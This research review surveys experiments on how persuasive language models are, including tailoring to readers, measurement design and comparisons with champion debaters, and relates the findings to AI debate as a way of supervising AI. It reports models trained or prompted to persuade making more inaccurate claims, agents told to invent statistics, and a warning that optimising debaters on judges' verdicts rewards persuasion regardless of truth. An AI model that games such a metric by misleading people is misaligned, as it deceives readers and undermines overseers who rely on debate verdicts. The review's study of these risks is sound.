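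*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, the study that introduced transsuasion, tested whether language models could pick the more popular of two tweets. The same company had posted both tweets within 45 days, and they meant roughly the same thing, but one got many more likes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, picked correctly about 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With ten examples, it reached about 61%. Professional marketers may not be much better, since the budget one large company gave each advertisement was only weakly related to how well it performed. A much smaller language model trained on tweets and their likes picked correctly 76% to 81% of the time.

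GPT-4o did much better at rewriting the less popular tweet. In a tournament scored like chess, its rating implies that its rewrites would beat the unpopular originals about 83% of the time and the popular ones about 35%. (The abstract reverses the second result, saying that GPT-4o *loses* 36% of the time.) It seems that a model can be good at writing persuasive text but bad at recognising it. However, the tournament was judged by another model, not by readers. That model was trained on the likes, including those of the test tweets, but still picked the more popular tweet only about four times in five. Likes are also weak evidence that a tweet changed anyone's beliefs.

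By the referee's scores, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 raised the expected likes of poor and middling tweets but lowered those of tweets that had already done well. This is relevant to the suspicion that El Baff's models mainly fixed bad writing.

A language model can also play the reader. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested simulated readers with a persuader that only repeated, without giving reasons, that a statement was true or that it was false. Two ordinary kinds of simulated reader changed their beliefs more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, on a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated reader's belief moved by 0.003 in response to GPT-5 and by 0.89 in response to the repetition.

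The choice of simulated reader also changed which persuader ranked highest. When Moore and colleagues ranked the repeater against five capable models, it came first with one kind of simulated reader, second with another, and last with one they designed, which keeps an explicit network of related beliefs and updates it by fixed rules. They consider this reader more human-like, though the evidence is mixed. A language model judged its conversations about as human-like as real ones, but the reader was only slightly better than the ordinary simulations at predicting how particular people's beliefs changed.

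Noels and colleagues report similar failures in other studies. In one, models' scores for persuasiveness correlated poorly with how far human attitudes had shifted. In another, personalised chatbots led simulated users to behave in a much more environmentally friendly way, but did not significantly change real participants' behaviour compared with a chatbot that wasn't personalised. The second failure is more worrying here because the simulation falsely indicated that tailoring helped.

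### Attitudes and control groups

The most direct way to measure persuasion is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to read a persuasive message or not, then ask everyone to rate their attitude, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' averages.

A propaganda experiment that Noels and colleagues describe shows why the control group matters. Of the people who read a propaganda article, 47% agreed with its thesis, but so did about 24% of people who had read nothing. The article therefore raised agreement by about 23 percentage points.

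Measuring persuasion requires a control group as well as asking the same people before and after. In the human experiments by Moore and colleagues, the chatbot argued against whichever side the participant started on. Someone whose first answer happened to be more extreme than their real view would probably answer closer to the middle the second time, and so appear to have been persuaded. The control participants talked to a chatbot about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The change in their answers shows how much drift to expect without an argument on the issue.

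Experiments like these still rely on self-reports, usually collected minutes after reading. Asking the same question repeatedly can also encourage people to stick to their earlier answer. Averages can hide large differences between people. Moore and colleagues found that about half of their participants barely changed their views, while the rest shifted substantially early in the conversation and then partly reverted.

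### Finding one point of tailoring

To measure what tailoring adds, an experiment needs at least a tailored and a generic message. Let *C*, *G* and *T* be the average attitudes of people who read nothing, a generic message and a tailored one. Then:

persuasive effect of the generic message = *G* − *C*

persuasive effect of the tailored message = *T* − *C*

tailoring effect = (*T* − *C*) − (*G* − *C*) = *T* − *G*

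Suppose the control group averages 50, the generic group 55 and the tailored group 56. The generic message has a persuasive effect of 5 points and the tailored message 6, so the tailoring effect is 1 point. A study that reported only the 6 points would make tailoring look powerful, although the generic message achieved 5 of them without it.

One point is hard to detect because people's attitudes vary so much. With a standard deviation of *s* points and a true difference of *d* points, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

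*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning that four out of five experiments would detect the difference. If *s* is 25, detecting the 5-point persuasive effect takes about 390 people per group. Detecting the 1-point tailoring effect takes about 9,800 per group, because a difference one-fifth as large requires 25 times as many people.

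An experiment with 390 people per group would detect the 1-point effect less than one time in ten. A difference would have to reach about 3.5 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the real effect at least threefold. Researchers can reduce the number of participants needed by measuring attitudes beforehand and adjusting for them. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, the experiment would still need about 3,500 people per group.

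Even a reliable difference between *T* and *G* has more than one explanation. A prompt that asks for a message to a conservative nurse in Ohio might simply produce more vivid writing than a prompt that asks for a message to anybody. Some researchers therefore add people who receive a message tailored to somebody else. The nurse might get the one for a liberal student in Oregon, with the same amount of tailoring aimed at the wrong person. These invented results show how that group helps:

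| Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to somebody else | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 | The fit with the reader adds a point |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | The tailoring prompt produces better messages for everyone |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | A good fit adds nothing, but a bad fit does harm |

The last row is a reason to keep the generic group as well. Researchers who compared only tailored and mismatched messages would find a 2-point gap there and might credit it to tailoring, even though the tailored message did no better than the generic one.

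### Where the truth drops out

None of these measures takes into account whether the conclusion is true. In the formulas above, *T*, *G* and *C* are averages of what people think, and they would be the same if the message were false. A vote or a delta records that somebody changed their mind, even if they were right before. Even cogency, which sounds closest to truth, requires only that the premises be acceptable, meaning that the audience could rationally believe them. Wachsmuth and colleagues explain that the definition uses acceptability instead of truth because truth is often unclear.

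These measures don't distinguish true arguments from false ones. That matters little to a researcher who only wants to know what persuades people, but a great deal once a developer trains a system to raise the score. If the plant's false case moves the juror 8 points and the family's true one moves her 5, any of these measures would favour the plant's, and training on the measure would produce more cases like it. The tweet researchers had to check the facts separately because likes alone would not have revealed mismatches between rewrites and originals. One of their checks put the factual match at 88%.

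A judge's verdict in a debate also measures an argument's effectiveness without measuring its truth. Experimenters can compare verdicts with the truth by choosing questions whose answers they already know, but a supervisor who uses debate because nobody can check the answer can't do this.

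## Does tailoring make AI arguments more persuasive?

On average, an AI message tailored to a reader persuades them about as well as a good generic message. Two large experiments on political opinions found no clear benefit from tailoring. Several other studies reported a benefit, but most compared well-matched messages with badly matched ones, or compared an AI that had information about its opponent with a human. There is stronger evidence that tailoring a message to the wrong person makes it less persuasive than that tailoring it to the right person helps.

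### Political messages for one voter

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports the fullest test of microtargeting, the practice of tailoring political messages to individual voters. In July 2023, the researchers had GPT-4, then the best public model, write arguments of about 200 words for 8,587 American adults. Participants first gave their age, religion, occupation, party, ideology and five other details. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of four issues. Most people (64%) read a message based on one to nine of their own details, 16% read a generic message, 10% read a message based on incorrect details, and 10% read nothing.

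The generic message was a strong competitor. Its prompt, like the tailored one, told GPT-4 to act as an expert in political persuasion and to choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum effect. These were the persuasive effects, in percentage points:

| Issue | Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
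| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All four, weighted by precision | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Overall, the tailoring effect was −1.4 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23). That *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −3.6 to +0.9, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely, at least with this model and this prompt. Tailored messages did significantly worse than generic ones on China and NATO. They did better only on digital privacy, but that difference wasn't significant, and messages written for somebody else did just as well.

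Giving GPT-4 more details about the reader didn't make its messages more persuasive. Each extra detail changed the persuasive effect by 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and no single detail, including party or ideology, worked better than the others. Readers also barely noticed that the messages were tailored to them. Readers of a tailored message were only 4.3 points more likely than readers of a generic one to say it would appeal most to people somewhat similar to themselves.

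Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies described below, wrote to the journal to warn against treating this result as proof that AI tailoring cannot work. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had already called their result a possible lower bound, since they had tested one model and one way of prompting it.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached much the same result with more sensitive measurements, because they asked people's views before and after the persuasion attempt. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on the place of teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's starting position. Some participants read a generic message, and some read one tailored to their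 survey answers about themselves. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a therapy technique that draws out people's own reasons for change.

Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points compared with a control group. The tailored message did about as well as the generic one, and so did the conversation with direct arguments. Motivational interviewing, which the researchers had expected to work best, was often the weakest. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points between approaches, so they may have missed a smaller effect of tailoring.

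Argyle and colleagues also checked how the messages differed. They had a model summarise each message's core argument in a sentence, and mapped the summaries by meaning. The full texts of the tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters, but the core arguments overlapped heavily. The researchers consider this a strength of the design because it means neither group got better arguments. But it also suggests that GPT-4 tailored the presentation and mostly kept the same reasons. Moral reframing is supposed to work by changing the reason, so we may learn little about it from this result.

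*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personal stories instead of arguments. It compared a factual climate report with two AI-written letters from the future, one generic and one personalised, among 1,654 parents. The personalised letter was no more persuasive than the generic one. However, neither letter raised support for climate policy or willingness to donate significantly more than the report did, so there was no advantage for personalisation to increase.

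### Studies that favour tailoring

Matz and colleagues report that personalised messages had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones across four studies, which used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and had 1,788 participants in total. In the first three studies, though, the "non-personalised" messages were aimed at a different personality or set of values.

The most careful of these comparisons had 320 participants, each of whom saw one version of an iPhone advertisement, written for extraverts or introverts, and one version of a climate speech, based on fairness or loyalty. Participants rated a message as more effective when it matched their personality or moral values. The standardised effect was 0.25 for the advertisement (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.47) and 0.23 for the speech (0.02 to 0.43). The effects on how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician were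 0.04 and 0.08, and neither was statistically significant.

Only the fourth study included generic messages. In it, Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people whose personalities they already knew, and had GPT-3.5 write advertisements for trainers and for a weekend in Rome that suited each person's most pronounced trait. The generic advertisements came from prompts such as "Write a short ad for a Nike Sneaker", and were probably a weaker comparison than messages from a model told to act as an expert in persuasion. The researchers used a single trait because, when given fuller profiles, the model tended to list appeals to each trait without combining them.

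*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) examined political advertisements matched to personality, with samples of 440 and 804 people in its first study. Noels and colleagues summarise the result as an advantage over generic advertisements, but the measure was again how persuasive people found the advertisements. The analysis also scored how closely an advertisement matched its reader, and a low score could mean either a bad match or a neutral message.

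The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had participants debate either another person or GPT-4, and sometimes told the opponent the participant's basic demographics. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human without this information, but significantly more persuasive with it, raising the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with human opponents.

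These results don't show that the facts made the difference. One significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two differ, especially with only 300 people in each comparison, the number that *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* gives. The tailoring effect is the gap between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them, which the 81.2% doesn't measure. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cites the figure as the gain over a persuader with no personal data, and on that basis personalises every persuasive message in its own experiment.

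A debate study by Timm and colleagues (2025) shows how easily personalisation can be mistaken for the cause of an AI's persuasiveness. According to Noels and colleagues, the study's AI agents held personalised debates and were much more persuasive than ordinary human arguments. The agents were also told to make up plausible statistics. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, list the study among those that found no benefit from personalisation, so the invented statistics are a likelier explanation for the agents' success.

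Wei and colleagues tested a chatbot that adapted to participants' heart rate and pupil size. They found that adaptation shifted attitudes as well as ratings, though the 95% confidence interval for the additional attitude shift ran from 0.06 to 1.07 points. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when it adapted and in 12 of 46 when it didn't. This difference is far larger than those found for political messages, but it is probably an overestimate because the study had only 24 participants.

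The cause is also unclear. Wei and colleagues introduced the bodily signals and the instructions to adapt at the same time. The adapting chatbot also asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68% of its replies compared with 92% for the non-adapting one, so it may have persuaded people by being more assertive. Giving the adapting chatbot someone else's heartbeat would have tested whether the signals themselves mattered.

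### Ten cents for charity

The donation study by Caffier and colleagues avoids several of these problems. It included generic, correctly personalised and wrongly personalised appeals, and it measured donations. Participants read a short social media post for each of six cancer charities, then could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. The personalised posts targeted groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. The generic prompt was the same but left out the audience.

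In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly personalised ones. The gain over generic posts was statistically significant (standardised effect 0.12, confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21) but small. On a ten-cent bonus, it was about a quarter of a cent per post.

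It's not clear that AI tailoring produced this gain. The second experiment reused the GPT-4.5 posts from the first, and only the participants and the human posts changed. Behavioural science students and graduates wrote the first set of human posts, for all kinds of audiences. For the second set, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for prizes. The reported gain is for human and GPT-4.5 posts combined. The effect of personalisation didn't differ significantly between the two, but the experiment was too small to rule out a difference.

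Personalisation did not appear to make GPT-4.5's posts more persuasive. In the second experiment, participants rated its personalised posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its generic posts 4.94.

### Aiming at the wrong person

GPT-4.5's wrongly personalised posts scored only 4.55. Caffier and colleagues mismatched posts and readers as completely as they could, so an older, religious, conservative man might read an appeal written for a young, non-religious, liberal woman. Ratings fell by a similar amount in the first experiment. Ratings of human-written posts did not fall significantly when the wrong reader saw them, perhaps because the human writers relied less on the profile than GPT-4.5 did.

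Hackenburg and Margetts found the same thing with attitudes. Their wrongly tailored messages had half the persuasive effect of generic ones (3.1 points compared with 6.2), a significant difference (*p* = 0.016). On NATO, tailoring to the wrong person removed nearly all of the effect.

GPT-4.5's matched posts beat its mismatched ones by 0.38 points in the second experiment, but the comparison with generic posts shows that the whole gap came from the mismatch. Matz and colleagues didn't test a generic message, so the gaps they found between matched and mismatched messages could have the same origin.

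Mismatched moral language can also put off people who already agree. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which liberals were less willing to share messages for causes they supported when the wording appealed to conservative values. Conservatives shared messages regardless of the moral wording. The research measured sharing, so it doesn't show that the messages would have changed fewer minds.

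This makes tailoring risky for a debater that knows little about the judge, since a wrong guess could leave it worse off than a plain argument would. The risk is much smaller in a protocol like that of Michael and colleagues, where the judge begins by stating an opinion.

### Values and party

Experiments on ideological and moral framing are the most relevant to a judge with political loyalties, but few of them isolate the effect of the framing. In the Moral Debater study, an early example, six raters ranked arguments in sets of three. Two of the three had a moral frame, so random ranking would have put a morally framed argument first 67% of the time. Conservatives put one first 75% of the time and liberals 63%. Alshomary and colleagues nevertheless took the result as a sign that conservatives were more susceptible to moral arguments.

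In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test, with 4,955 participants. They had GPT-4 imitate the language and beliefs of an American political party when writing about divisive issues. Overall, they found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between these messages and those GPT-4 wrote without playing a role. Imitating a party is only a rough form of tailoring, but it is close to what a debater might try if it knew only the judge's party.

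Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tailored arguments to people's values more precisely. They randomised 2,877 Americans to either a short conversation with GPT-4o about transgender rights or no conversation. They gave GPT-4o each participant's answers to a moral foundations questionnaire and instructed it to argue from the values that mattered most to that person. Participants who had the conversation felt 4 to 5 points warmer toward transgender people on a 100-point scale, but a week later most of the effects were no longer reliably detectable. The study did not include an untailored conversation for comparison, so Crabtree and colleagues don't claim that the tailoring was responsible.

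They had a transcript of every conversation and used a second model to score, from 0 to 100, how well GPT-4o's moral framing fitted each participant's values. Each additional 10 points of fit was associated with about 2 more points of warmth. This suggests that better-fitting framing increases warmth, but the fit was not randomised. GPT-4o's responses depended partly on the participant's replies, and participants who were already becoming warmer may have given it better openings to appeal to shared values.

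The transcripts also show that GPT-4o was not very good at tailoring its arguments. It relied most on fairness in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the participant's priorities. It gave loyalty, authority and purity somewhat more weight when the participant valued them, but it used both of a participant's top two values in only 36% of conversations. People who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity changed their attitudes less. This may be because the arguments didn't fit their values well, or because they were harder to persuade on this subject anyway.

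Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested whether tailoring an argument to a person's values makes it more persuasive when the AI already knows exactly what that person believes. Their two experiments involved 1,802 Republicans who thought that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Each participant described a specific claim, and an AI then checked it in conversation. In one version, the AI also tailored its case to the person's values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claim more than a control conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The largest changes were among participants who had most strongly denied the election result.

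None of these experiments measured conservatives' attitudes after showing them a conservative, a liberal and a generic version of the same argument. El Baff's study also lacked this comparison. Hackenburg and Margetts came closest, because party and ideology were among the details they gave GPT-4.

### Why the results conflict

The results look less contradictory when sorted by what each experiment compared and what it measured.

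| Experiment | Comparison for the tailored message | Outcome | Did tailoring help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Expert generic message | Attitude | No |
| Argyle and colleagues | Generic message | Attitude | No clear gain |
| Caffier and colleagues, all posts | Generic post | Donations | In one experiment of two |
| Caffier and colleagues, GPT-4.5 posts | Generic post | Ratings | No |
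| Matz and colleagues, 320 people | Message for a different type of person | Ratings | Yes |
| Matz and colleagues, 320 people | Message for a different type of person | Money offered | No clear gain |
| *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* | Human opponent | Attitude | Unclear |
| Wei and colleagues | Chatbot with no signals and no instructions to adapt | Ratings and attitude | Yes, in 24 people |
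| Hopkins and colleagues | Conversation about the same claim, without values | Belief | No clear gain |

Much of the difference in results comes from whether studies compare tailored messages with generic or mismatched ones. Two studies included both, so the effect of this choice can be separated from other causes. For attitudes in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment and for ratings of GPT-4.5's posts, mismatched messages did worse than generic ones, but matched messages did not do detectably better. In the second charity experiment, by contrast, donations were 2.6 percentage points higher with matched posts than with generic ones, and only 0.1 points lower with mismatched posts.

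Measuring ratings instead of attitudes only partly explains the results on tailoring. In the 320-person study, tailoring improved ratings without clearly affecting the money outcome, which fits the idea that people like a message that suits them without being moved by it. But in the second donation experiment, tailoring raised donations and left the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts unchanged, so ratings do not always exaggerate the benefit.

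Tailoring probably looks less effective when compared with a strong generic message, because less room for improvement remains. No experiment here tested this by varying the quality of the generic message. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support. When AI and human advertisers both wrote for a particular personality, 400 people chose the AI's advertisement 51.1% of the time. In a second study, where the advertisements used general appeals such as authority and scarcity, 800 people chose the AI's version 59.1% of the time. The AI's advantage therefore appeared mainly with general appeals, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

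Tailoring also works only if people respond differently to the same message, and those differences may be small. Hackenburg and Margetts cite a body of research in which political messages moved most groups by similar amounts. In the notation of the previous section, *φ* would then be close to zero for most arguments.

Coarse profiles may also explain the weak results, since they leave the model to guess why a person holds a view. The comparison of one detail with nine rules out adding more demographics as a simple remedy, but it doesn't test what happens when the model knows the person's own reasons. Hopkins and colleagues included the participant's specific claim in every AI conversation, so they can show that values added nothing detectable to it, but not how much the claim itself contributed. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), on replies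 to toxic posts, favours using context but describes the question as comparatively underexplored. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* randomised access to personal data on a much larger scale and found that personalisation had little effect compared with other factors.

Conversation may itself be a form of tailoring, because a chatbot can answer the objection a person has just raised even without a profile of them. That would help explain why a profile adds so little in a conversation. Argyle and colleagues tested part of this idea and found that six-turn conversations did no better than a single generic message, though they caution that longer conversations might work differently. Settling the question would require an experiment that compares a chatbot that responds to the person with one that delivers the same number of prepared arguments, each with and without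 a profile.

### Guessing and learning

Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or older models, so they can't rule out that the models of late 2026 tailor much better. The newer models tested so far have given similar results. GPT-4o defaulted to appeals to fairness when it should have appealed to loyalty, and GPT-4.5's tailored posts scored no higher than its generic ones. Better models also write better generic messages, so the effect of tailoring won't necessarily grow as models improve.

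Tailoring might become more effective if models develop a more accurate picture of their audiences. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in which none of nine models accurately reproduced the political opinions of 22 American demographic groups. They also suggest that training on human feedback may teach a model the most common view in each group, so that a message meant for one Democrat is written for a stereotypical one. GPT-4o's reliance on fairness could be a similar failure.

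Tailoring can be based on test results instead of a model's guesses. Before AI-written messages became common, Tappin and colleagues tested political messages on people and used machine learning to work out which message suited which group. By Hackenburg and Margetts's account, this gave a significant advantage over untargeted messages, though only on some issues. A debater in training can likewise learn which arguments persuade which judges, because it receives a reward after every verdict. The models in the experiments above received a profile and an instruction but never found out whether their messages had worked, so these experiments may underestimate how well a debater would learn to tailor its arguments.

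## What else makes AI persuasive, and does it favour the truth?

Language models persuade mostly by supplying a lot of relevant information quickly, and knowing who the reader is adds little by comparison. This does not necessarily favour the truth, because people respond to claims that sound factual whether or not they are accurate, and a model allowed to lie can promote a false belief about as well as it can correct one.

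### Size, training and instructions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compares these influences on the largest scale. From December 2024 to May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about political issues from a list of 707. The model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average set-up moved attitudes by 9.4 points. The researchers also estimated how much various changes added:

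| Change | Comparison | Extra persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's training | GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Conversation | Talking with GPT-4o instead of reading a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Training for persuasion | Llama models with a reward model instead of without one | 2.3 |
| Instructions | A prompt to give facts and evidence instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
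| Size | Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | Using information about the participant instead of none | 0.4 |

The benefit of size was clearest among openly available models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, which companies train in different and mostly secret ways, larger models weren't reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are thought to be much larger.

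The training for persuasion is worth describing in detail because it resembles what debate would do to a model. It used a reward model, which is a model that predicts how well a piece of text will score:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade people, along with the change in each person's attitude.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that change from the conversation so far.
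3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn.
4. The reward model picked the reply that it predicted would persuade the person most.

This method raised the persuasive effect of a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On commercial models, the same method added only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies were too alike to leave much choice. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

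They tested personalisation in three ways. They put the participant's attitude and written reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal data, and gave the same data to the reward model that chose replies. None added more than 1 point in any experiment. The personalised reward model is the most informative for debate because it learned from people's reactions, unlike the models in the smaller experiments on tailoring, and tailoring still gained little. However, it could only choose among a few drafts written under a single prompt. If the model writing the drafts were itself trained on the results, it might learn to tailor better.

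The instructions mattered more. Of eight strategies, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, the technique behind the Moral Debater, did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, a style of long, sympathetic conversation that campaigners use on doorsteps.

### More claims, less accuracy

To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect among all the set-ups, and 75% among those using commercial models.

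A model with web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall when persuasion rose. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The newer version was also more persuasive than the older one but about 13 percentage points less accurate. Adding the reward model to the Llama models reduced their accuracy by about 2 points. Training them to imitate persuasive conversations made them 5 points more accurate but no more persuasive.

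The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They also found that, for a given total number of claims, a higher number of inaccurate ones wasn't associated with more persuasion. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of pushing models to produce more facts, because they may run short of accurate ones.

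The researchers estimated that a system combining their most persuasive options would move attitudes by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. As a by-product, 30% of its roughly 22 claims per conversation would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average set-up.

### Against champion debaters

If persuasion depends on producing information quickly, AI should have an advantage over even the best human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, but most of the models were older ones from the GPT-3 or GPT-4 generation.

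*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* supersedes that result. Between October 2025 and May 2026, several researchers from the 707-issue study organised 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned more when they persuaded more. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2. No individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

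The researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their old conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

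Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length did close the gap. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Under these limits, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

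The limits reduced the AI's output from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to about 12. People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell about half as much. This fits the idea that the AI's advantage came from information. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims explained 75%.

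Listeners were poor at telling accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. Whether people thought a persuader had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of that persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Making more claims might persuade people because each claim adds a little weight, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The researchers also suggest that someone who hears more arguments is more likely to hear one that suits them. This could help explain why tailoring adds so little. A speaker who can make only three points needs to know which ones the listener will care about, but a model that makes 37 claims will probably include those points anyway. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, tailoring would help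 more when length is limited, because the model would have to choose which claims to make. Debaters face such limits in the game that Irving and colleagues designed.

### Quantity or the right evidence?

Later work makes it doubtful that more information always helps. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models of 2025 on 19,145 people, on the issues of the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second of two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error overlap, but Claude also came first in the earlier experiment.

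On immigration, the average model in the earlier experiment moved 20.3% of people, compared with 13.5% for a campaign video. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the video lasted at most a minute and a typical conversation had seven turns.

Chen and colleagues used the information prompt that had worked best in the 707-issue study. It made no difference overall. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers weren't more persuasive. Conversations in which the model urged people to take some action were more persuasive, though this may be because models suggest action to people who already seem convinced.

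Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, took a more direct approach by removing possible causes of persuasion one at a time. Their participants were Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, and then GPT-4 tried to talk them out of it. These were some of the results, on a 100-point scale of belief:

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
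|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI told to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |

Only the ban on facts and reasoning made a detectable difference. Without them, the model turned to analogies, stories and appeals to sympathy for the people affected by the events. The short replies used half as many words and a third fewer claims (18 instead of 26), without detectably weakening the effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that the *right* counterevidence may matter, rather than the amount. Their experiment could only detect differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so it could have missed a modest benefit from extra claims. The ban may also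 have made the model worse in general, an objection Chen and colleagues raise to an earlier study that used a similar restriction.

These findings may be compatible with the earlier ones. Participants in *Just the Facts* had explained their reasons in advance, so the model could choose evidence that addressed them. In most political experiments the model couldn't do this, and may have made many claims instead. But the 707-issue study also gave some models the participant's written reasons, and this added less than a point. Political attitudes may depend less on particular pieces of evidence than beliefs about what happened on 9/11. A debate judge usually has to settle a factual question, so the conspiracy experiments may be the better guide to debate.

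Information also does less to change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. A strategy's effect on attitudes had no detectable correlation with its effect on signing. A verdict in a debate is closer to a stated belief than to a petition signature, so the results on attitudes are probably more relevant here.

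### Does the truth have an advantage?

None of this shows whether people are easier to persuade of true claims than false ones. The truth advantage is how much more persuasive an argument for a true claim is than an equally skilled argument for a false one. Measuring it requires an experiment in which the same persuader argues both sides to similar people.

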